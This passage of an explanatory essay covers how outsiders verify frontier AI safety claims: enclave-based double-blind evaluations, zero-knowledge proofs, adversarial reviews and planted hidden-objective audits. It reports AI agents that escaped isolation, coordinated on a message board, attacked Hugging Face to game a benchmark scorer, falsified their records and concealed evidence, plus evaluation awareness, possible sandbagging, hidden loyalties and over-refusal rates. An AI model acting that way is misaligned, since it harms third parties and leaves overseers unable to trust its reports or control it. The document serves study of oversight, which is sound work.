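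The audit checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, mainly to write and follow its own safety framework. A developer could therefore pass with an undemanding framework. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues found in January that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria existed for advanced AI. The auditor and the developer who hired it will have to decide much of what a good audit involves.

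The technology vendor Carahsoft puts the penalties for breaking the law at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If similar fines applied to an auditor who stood to lose $3 million in fees by reporting honestly, even the larger fine would not deter a false report unless detection were certain.

Brundage and colleagues report that the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model has gone on the market. Companies choose whether to sign, and those that sign and comply are presumed to meet the EU's AI Act. Many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

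Under the Code, too, the company chooses its evaluators, because each signatory has to find its own. Brundage and his co-authors mention no rule about who pays them. The duty also applies only as far as the company can find qualified assessors. A few hundred specialists work worldwide, so a company could justifiably report that it had found none.

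## Testing a model when neither side will show the other its secrets

An independent auditor still needs access to the model, but this is hard to arrange because each side has secrets to keep from the other. Evaluators usually send their test questions through the developer's API, the interface that lets outside programs use a model, so the developer's servers receive the questions in readable form. If the questions end up in training data, the next model may score well only because it has seen the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. A developer can promise not to log the questions, but the evaluator has no way to check. Some questions may also be classified, such as those a government uses to test whether a model can help build a weapon.

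The developer could instead hand over the weights, but a leak would give away the product of an enormous investment and let others run the model without its safeguards. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's unencrypted weights in order to keep a test secret. With the weights, evaluators could also examine the model's internal activity, not just its answers. *Double Blind Evals* focuses on the developer's fear of theft and the evaluator's fear of leaks. An earlier position paper, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), argued that existing arrangements protected evaluators' secrets especially badly.

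### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a technician who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

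Encryption does not protect the questions if the program inside the enclave sends them out. The evaluator therefore also needs attestation, a signed report from the hardware of what software it is running. As each layer of software loads, the previous layer computes a hash of the new layer, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the hashes, and the evaluator compares them with the hashes of software that somebody has inspected. This works only if outsiders can rebuild the software from its published source code and get an identical file. Otherwise the evaluator knows that some fixed program is running, but not which one. The evaluator also supplies a new random number that the report must include, so that nobody can reuse an old report.

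Trask and colleagues build a test for two distrustful parties out of these pieces:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test, and one of them starts an enclave on a cloud service. The host can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Both sides request an attestation and check it.
3. If necessary, each side uploads a fake model or fake questions, so that the other can write code that will fit the real ones.
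4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the questions and the code for the test. Everything travels through encrypted channels.
5. Each side reviews the other's code and approves or rejects it.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code, sends the result to whoever they agreed should get it, and shuts down.

The code can also contain trade secrets, so either side may black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions do things like adding arrays of numbers, and none can send data over a network. A program called syft-restrict checks the hidden parts against the list. The evaluator can then approve code it has not fully read, because the hidden part cannot pass on the questions.

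Both sides have to approve every run, so the developer can refuse any test it dislikes. The evaluator can then run that test only if a law or contract obliges the developer to take part.

### The Gemini pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first use of this method with real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the aim as keeping the model's weights from the evaluator and the questions from Google. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google released in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest of its generation.

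The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran separate tests. AVERI is a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, who also led the proposal for AI Assurance Levels. It used questions that no model had ever processed, from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. Both organisations submitted and approved code through PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, as described in its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

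The enclave ran on Google's own cloud. An Intel processor encrypted the main memory, and a single NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models, provided its own protected environment. Only AVERI decrypted the questions and answers from its test, and its staff graded the answers. According to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few small-scale figures. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method can work but not how safe the model is. AVERI took no payment for the test. Its policy is to refuse cash from leading AI companies, though it accepts free API use from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

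Trask and colleagues put the loss of computing speed below 5 per cent, using NVIDIA's figure from 2023 rather than a measurement from the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review took far more effort than the computing.

They also name three weaknesses. First, running Gemini entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's proprietary functions remained. AVERI therefore could not inspect all of the code or check it all against the approved list, and it knowingly accepted this. Second, outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system but could not reproduce the individual builds, which require private signing keys. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

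These weaknesses are more serious together, because an enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In this pilot the cloud provider was Google, the company AVERI was hiding its questions from. Google could have tried to read them through the uninspected code or a false verification, though either would have required deliberate tampering and there is no sign that it tried. The pilot therefore protected the questions well against an accident, such as being left in a log that a training team later uses, but less well against a determined developer. A repeat on another company's cloud, with the evaluator verifying the attestation itself, would be a much stronger test.

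Half of the technical report's thirty authors list Google as an affiliation, including the lead author, who also belongs to OpenMined. The report openly describes the pilot's shortcomings, but most of the people assessing the method also built it.

### Earlier prototypes and larger models

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 forerunner of the pilot, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). Neither side used real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The outside researcher could also see the model's full design. With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was spent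 moving the data, running the test and returning the results.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) added a public log, where the enclave publishes a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Such a log could expose selective reporting if it included every run. Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on the Chatbot Arena ranking before releasing Llama 4, according to research that MINT Research checked. A developer that does this can choose to publish only its best score.

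The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion numerical weights, on an Amazon enclave that could not use a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. The researchers compressed the model to fit into memory by storing its weights at lower precision. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The same number of processor cores without an enclave cost $2.61, and a GPU running the uncompressed model cost $0.12. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second and the GPU 202. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4 per cent inside the enclave and 52.6 per cent outside it, so the enclave itself made little difference to the score. The uncompressed model scored 58.9 per cent.

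Most of that expense came from working without a GPU, and newer enclaves include them. In 2026 Pour Demain, a Brussels policy think tank, tested GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs in an enclave. Its evaluators could also record the model's internal activity, which AVERI's test did not involve. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the enclave slowed this work by about a third, but ordinary use of the model by only about 7 per cent. The enclave has to encrypt data passing between the processor and the GPUs, and the tool for recording internal activity makes them exchange data much more often. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave, but their measurements show that the method can handle far larger models than Flash-Lite.

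*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes current enclaves as typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. Splitting a model across many machines also gives an attacker new clues, such as the timing of messages between the machines.

### Proof by mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights or relying on a special chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that ties the developer to those weights without revealing them. The developer can then send each answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it from the question. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights or rerunning the model.

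To make the proof, the developer turns the model's calculation into a long list of equations, one for each small step, and commits to all the intermediate values. It then encodes the list as polynomials (expressions such as *x*² + 3*x* + 1). A single false step produces a different polynomial, and two different polynomials can agree at only a few points, at most 1,000 if their degree is 1,000. If the verifier then picks one of a trillion points at random, a false polynomial has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing. Real systems make many such checks. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the developer mixes in random numbers so that the values the verifier sees reveal nothing about the weights.

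Proofs like these were too slow for large models for a long time, but they have improved quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that *zkLLM*, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Proving is even slower on ordinary processors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports almost nine minutes for 16 tokens from the largest version of GPT-2 it tested. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a much faster system and compares it with FlashProve, a rival from Anthropic.

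| System | Model | Length of text | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 seconds on 32 processor threads |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion parameters | One run | 388 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, about 401 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on one GPU, averaged over batches of 24 |

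FlashProve benefits from a model that uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the most likely next token, while a Sable proof covers a whole reply, including where it ends.

Making a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the text. Proving 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so a test with 10,000 questions of that length would cost about $640. That is cheap for an audit, but a company answering a billion such requests a day would pay $64 million a day to prove every answer. It could instead prove a random sample, if it committed to its answers before learning which ones the verifier would pick.

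Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so two tests of 10,000 questions each would be enough. FlashProve hides the weights, but each of its commitments works for at most 688,127 batches. Its successor, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), has no such limit, but it must store about 32 bytes per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick.

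AI models normally use rounded decimal arithmetic, and the results can vary slightly with the order of the operations. A proof needs whole numbers and a single correct result, so Sable converts the model into a whole-number version. The original and converted versions had the same most likely next token at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text. On tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, the converted versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals. The proofs would apply to what customers use only if the developer gave them the converted version.

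These systems do not hide the questions from the developer, who has to read each one to compute the answer. An evaluator with secret questions still needs an enclave, or has to accept that each question can be used only once.

Researchers are also trying to prove how a developer trained a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Each proof covered a challenge of 512 tokens, a tiny fraction of a normal training run.

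### What a valid result leaves open

A correct attestation or proof shows that certain code ran on a certain model and produced a certain result. The developer could still give customers a different model. An enclave can record a fingerprint of the weights it received, but somebody then has to compare it with the fingerprint of the model that customers use. McCann-Sayles and Verma's claim that an enclave lets auditors know they are testing the correct weights is therefore too strong.

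In *Attestable Audits*, the developer also serves customers from an enclave, which will not start if the model's hash differs from the one in the audit log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the model and its audit score. However, the developer may have a compressed version of the model audited and release the full one. The enclave can prove that one came from the other, but the gap in their MMLU scores shows that they may not perform equally well.

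Instructions, filters and tools also change how a model behaves, even when the weights stay the same. Microsoft's Azure cloud offers an enclave service that publishes which versions of the model, the software and the operator's standing instructions it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Such checks protect customers, but they do not cover models that a developer runs only internally, as OpenAI did with the agents that used the German wiki, because there is no customer to request the report.

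A test can also produce a valid result without measuring danger. A model might refuse every harmful request when asked single questions and still cause damage when it works alone for days. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder to judge, because outside experts cannot criticise a test they have not seen. One remedy is to publish questions after retiring them. MLCommons already keeps reserve sets so that it can rotate the questions in AILuminate.

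Secrecy also doesn't prevent evaluation awareness, because the model itself has to read the questions. One response is to test whether a model can recognise its situation and get around oversight. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* argued that the Gemini models of the time were very unlikely to be able to scheme successfully, because they failed such tests. This is harder to argue for newer models, since OpenAI reported evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra, and a sufficiently capable model could fail on purpose. Recording a model's internal activity, as Pour Demain did, may give better evidence than its answers alone. A test could still miss a hidden loyalty if it never includes the one phrase that activates it.

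### Who still has to be trusted

Everyone who uses an enclave relies on the chip maker. Outsiders cannot rebuild the lowest layers of a chip's software, because the source code is secret. If the maker's certification keys leaked, anyone who had them could make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave, and an evaluator would send it the test questions. Chips that enforce rules signed jointly by several parties would depend on the maker in the same way.

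Security also depends on who has physical access to the machine. The AViD summary warns that enclaves usually offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and that attestation alone is probably insufficient when a hostile state controls the data centre. It suggests adding tamper-evident enclosures and separate sensors that measure power use. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves. After researchers discover a flaw, evaluators can refuse to use chips with the old software, but they cannot take back questions already leaked.

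Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely. Suppose each of three enclaves has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. An attacker would have to control all three to fake matching results, and the chance that all three are compromised is about 1 in 8,000. But one compromised enclave is enough to leak the weights or the questions, and the chance of at least one is about 14 per cent. An evaluator could reduce the damage by using several enclaves for questions it is willing to publish and only one for its most sensitive questions.

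A verifier who uses a zero-knowledge proof relies on the cryptography and on the software being correct. Anthropic has a machine-checked proof that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but it has only tested the programs that implement it. A bug in the program that checks the proofs could cause it to accept a false one.

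## Outside challenge to a company's safety claims

An enclave can show that a test ran as agreed, but not that the result supports the company's conclusion. A company has little reason to look for weak points in the case for its own product, so adversarial review gives that job to an outside challenger. The developer states a claim, such as that a model is very unlikely to sabotage its users' work, and sets out the evidence. The challenger then tries to find flaws in the argument, and a third party judges who is right.

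An auditor compares a company's conduct with an existing standard. Under the Illinois law, for example, the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework. A challenger can argue that the framework is too weak, or that the company followed it and still drew the wrong conclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated AI research would have satisfied an auditor who only had to confirm that the company had published its reasoning. But METR concluded that the reasoning did not adequately support the conclusion. It found that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence of overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

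METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an early example of an outside challenge to a company's safety claims. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR published its own assessment. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

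Neither exchange had a judge. Readers could compare the two documents, but they could not see the private evidence, and Anthropic decided what to do about the criticism. This is a serious gap because a determined challenger can find some fault in almost any argument, and somebody has to decide which faults matter.

### Planting a problem to see who finds it

In a real review, nobody knows what the challenger has missed. Researchers can get around this by planting the problem themselves.

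In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model to have a hidden objective. In a common training method, a second model, called a reward model, scores answers, and the main model learns to give answers that score well. Reward models have biases, so the main model could learn to aim for high scores instead of helping the user. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 invented reward-model biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a model on them. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases left out of this second stage, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores.

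Four teams that had not been told the model's objective had three days to look for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions through an API and did not find it.

The successful teams used unusual prompts, searched the training data and examined the model's internal activity with a tool that splits it into components people can label. The experiment could not show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the same three teams had both. The data also made the task easier than it might be in practice, because the documents described the biases openly. A team that noticed an odd habit could search for it and find an explanation, whereas an executive who planted a secret loyalty would probably not leave such documents behind.

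Experiments like this help interpret a review that finds nothing. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective, and a challenger finds it three times out of four and never raises a false alarm. If the challenger finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden objective falls from 10 per cent to 2.7 per cent. If the challenger would find it only one time in ten, the chance falls to 9.1 per cent. A challenger should therefore first show that it can find planted problems with the access it has, although four teams are too few to estimate a real success rate.

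Later in 2025 Anthropic gave the same puzzle to AI agents. A single agent found the cause in 13 per cent of attempts, and combining the findings of many separate investigations raised this to 42 per cent. The increase suggests that one investigation can easily miss a clue that another finds.

Sheshadri and colleagues, in *AuditBench* (2026), built a larger set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties. None of the models admits to its behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent investigating them did best with tools that used other models to generate varied questions. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but less. This is consistent with the failure of the API-only team in 2025, since that team had no training data either, and an AI agent may be worse than a human specialist at using information about a model's internals.

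The method of planting the behaviour made a large difference to how easily auditors caught it. Models that learned it from written documents were easier to catch than models that learned it from demonstrations, and more training against confessing made detection harder still. Somebody planting a real loyalty could choose the methods hardest to detect. A loyalty that had no effect until a constitutional crisis would also give an investigator much less to find than a habit that shows up in ordinary conversation. These experiments show that auditors can detect some hidden loyalties, but they don't support a claim that a particular model has none.

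### Rivals as challengers

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers.

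A rival AI company has expertise that few outside evaluators can match. It doesn't need to be paid, and it benefits commercially from exposing a real flaw. It also benefits from exaggerating a small one or choosing tests that favour its own approach. For example, a company that trains its models to attempt most questions may treat frequent refusals as a fault, even though a company more worried about false answers may treat them as caution. Anthropic's favourable result for OpenAI's o3 is more convincing because it went against Anthropic's own commercial interest.

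Rivals may also go easy on each other. Each company knows that the other will test it in return, and Tirole's argument about long relationships applies because each can answer a lenient report with one of its own. They also compete for the same customers and may both want to persuade governments that they can check each other without regulation.

Companies are unlikely to show a competitor their training data or a model's internals, so OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with roughly the same access as the team that failed in Marks's experiment. Before the results came out, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI group's access to Claude, alleging a violation of its terms of service. OpenAI said this was unrelated to the tests, but a commercial dispute like this could end a safety exercise. Cross-testing can reveal faults that appear in a model's answers, but it is a poor way to find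 anything a company has deliberately hidden.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR got much more access to a company's confidential information when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps to build the next, outsiders have less time to examine one model before the company is using its successor. According to the public August risk report, AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

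The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

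Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They based this partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

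The cause of the speed-up is less certain. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it by October, but Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for the training run, and the idea may not work.

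The private version of the August report was less confident than the public one. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just under two and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But the private text also included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was not necessarily false, but readers could not have known from it how close the estimate was to two.

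In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The timing doesn't prove that METR's criticism caused the announcement.

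Outsiders can check only part of METR's case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help competitors speed up their own work. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had removed material and state whether a finding depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

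Anthropic's reason is fair, because details of how to speed up AI research could worsen the race that worries METR. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But a company could give the same reason for removing evidence that was merely embarrassing, and only someone who had read the evidence could tell the difference. Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. Legislators or a regulator with access to the secret material could make that judgment, although the public would have to trust them too.

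### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The investigation of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 was harder, because both the company and the AI systems could have misled the investigators. On July 8 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into software through a specified weakness. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken in the specified way. Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

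OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark would score them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help their peers.

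The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. For that visit, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions and written reasoning, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site. On the last visit, it added 1,196 transcripts from the agents that a simple search linked to the message board. The two sets overlapped, so the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts in all.

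They also checked how complete the collection was by picking 100 messages from the board at random and trying to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. This method is useful for any challenger because it uses one set of records to look for gaps in another.

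At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained entries that the agents had falsified. Wijk and colleagues expected the true number to be somewhat higher, because their search had missed some cases they knew about. All the falsifications they found were small tests and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones. In the reasoning they read, the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people, but a record falsified for that purpose can also mislead a human investigator.

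The message board may not have been intact either when OpenAI copied it on July 20. According to the company, agents had gained administrator permissions on the system hosting the board by July 19, which probably allowed them to edit or delete messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had changed much, since they had little reason to. But the investigators did not have the later transcripts that might have settled the question, because OpenAI had limited the investigation to events up to July 13.

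### AI systems as readers of the evidence

Three people could not have read all this material, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens each, one person reading 300 tokens a minute for eight hours a day would need about 80 working years to read them. The investigators instead used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mainly to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the records.

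About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself, and nearly all the rest ran on an unreleased research model. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they could not rule it out and were not confident that they would have noticed. They also thought that reading the transcripts might make it more likely to side with the agents.

The investigators found ordinary mistakes in the AI analysts' work. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials and a misleading label to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The AI analysts wrote more than a thousand pages, much of it hard to follow, so the investigators often had to accept work they could not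 fully check.

Using a model from another company would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, although different models can share errors. The safer approach for a challenger with limited time is to have people read a random sample of the original records as well as the extracts an AI system has chosen. A sample may miss rare events, but it gives some idea of how often the AI system's summaries are wrong.

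### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, cooperation between agents, and whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question, which was reasonable given the number of impossible tasks but also drew attention to a cause outside the company.

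The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators could therefore describe in detail what the agents had done, but could not say whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

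OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty word-for-word quotations in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. The investigators also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before it came out.

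Critics of the arrangement said the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and that no other industry would call such an investigation independent. They pointed out that OpenAI could refuse access next time if it disliked the findings. In their view, the company got credit for inviting outsiders without accepting real scrutiny. Some wanted the law to require an outside investigation of serious incidents, with the kind of access that accident investigators have.

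Wijk and colleagues had conceded part of this in their report. They wrote that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. These concerns affected their decisions as they drafted, edited and redacted the report, but they stood by their main findings. They also praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data whenever asked, and they thought the investigation set a strong precedent.

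The investigators' findings about the week of the attack deserve considerable trust, because the report includes much that embarrasses OpenAI and explains how they tested their data and where the tests fell short. But the critics are right about the choice of questions, since accurate answers to seven questions reveal little about the ones OpenAI excluded. They are also right about METR's need for access. By August 2026, METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could afford to refuse company fees, but it still depends on OpenAI for access to the company's records.

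Later work covered a little of what the investigation had left out. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and had found new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had also found several. Attacking a safeguard has an advantage over reviewing a company's description of it, because a successful attack is hard to dispute.

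### Reviewing the training run

Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception, argued in July 2026 for outside review of training runs as well as finished models. The Hugging Face incident strongly supports this proposal. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a review limited to new products might not have covered it. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. An outsider following the training could have warned of the problem about two months before the attack.

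Training records can also help explain why a finished model behaves as it does. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another. The investigators could not pursue this because the origins of the behaviour were outside their scope. A reviewer with the training records could have checked which kinds of cooperation the company had rewarded and whether earlier versions of the model behaved the same way.

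Evaluation awareness strengthens the argument, because a model that recognises a test cannot so easily change the data its developer used months earlier. All the successful teams in Marks's experiment had that data. Early review would be especially valuable for detecting a secret loyalty. In Forethought's scenario, one generation of AI systems plants the loyalty in the next, and the army's inspectors see only the last generation.

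Before training, a reviewer could examine the data and what the developer plans to reward. During the run, the reviewer could test copies of the model saved at regular intervals and read reports of unexpected behaviour. Afterwards, the reviewer could check that the released model came from the run the developer described. Much of this could happen while training continued, so it need not cause a long delay unless the reviewer had the power to pause the run.

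Developers have good reason to resist such a review, since training methods are among their most valuable secrets. Anthropic's redactions show how little of the review might reach the public. The records would also be even larger than those from the Hugging Face attack, so reviewers would rely more on AI to read them. A training run can produce a dangerous ability that nobody tests for, so reviewers would still have to test the finished model.

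### What a challenger needs

A challenger needs to choose at least some of the questions. On July 28, 2026, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a list of questions that an outside investigation of misbehaving agents should answer. Six of OpenAI's seven questions closely matched items on the list, but the agreement omitted METR's questions about broader patterns, more severe behaviour and the role of training. A company can reasonably object that a question is irrelevant or would expose a secret, but if it also has the final say, it can exclude questions about the weakest part of its case.

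The challenger also needs original records, including those the company considers unimportant. Somebody should copy them soon after an incident to storage that neither the AI systems nor the managers under investigation can alter. In October METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical systems, because AI systems had begun to cover up evidence. Preserving the model matters as well. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the attack, and said even its own researchers could not use it. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing how the model behaved in different circumstances.

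A right to report obstruction lets readers know when the company has withheld something. Review terms have varied even between reviews of the same document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a veto makes even favourable reviews harder to trust. If a company commissioned ten reviews and blocked the three worst, the public would see the seven most favourable and would not know the others existed. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future, because Anthropic had since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

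METR's later assessment of Anthropic had better terms because METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. Assessors should also be able to disclose refused requests, missing records and limits on their questions. Disclosure alone may not change a company's behaviour, because a company would rather be reported as withholding evidence than receive a damaging finding. A regulator could give the company a reason to cooperate by treating a safety claim as unproven whenever the company withholds the evidence needed to check it.

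## Using AI systems to check AI systems and their developers

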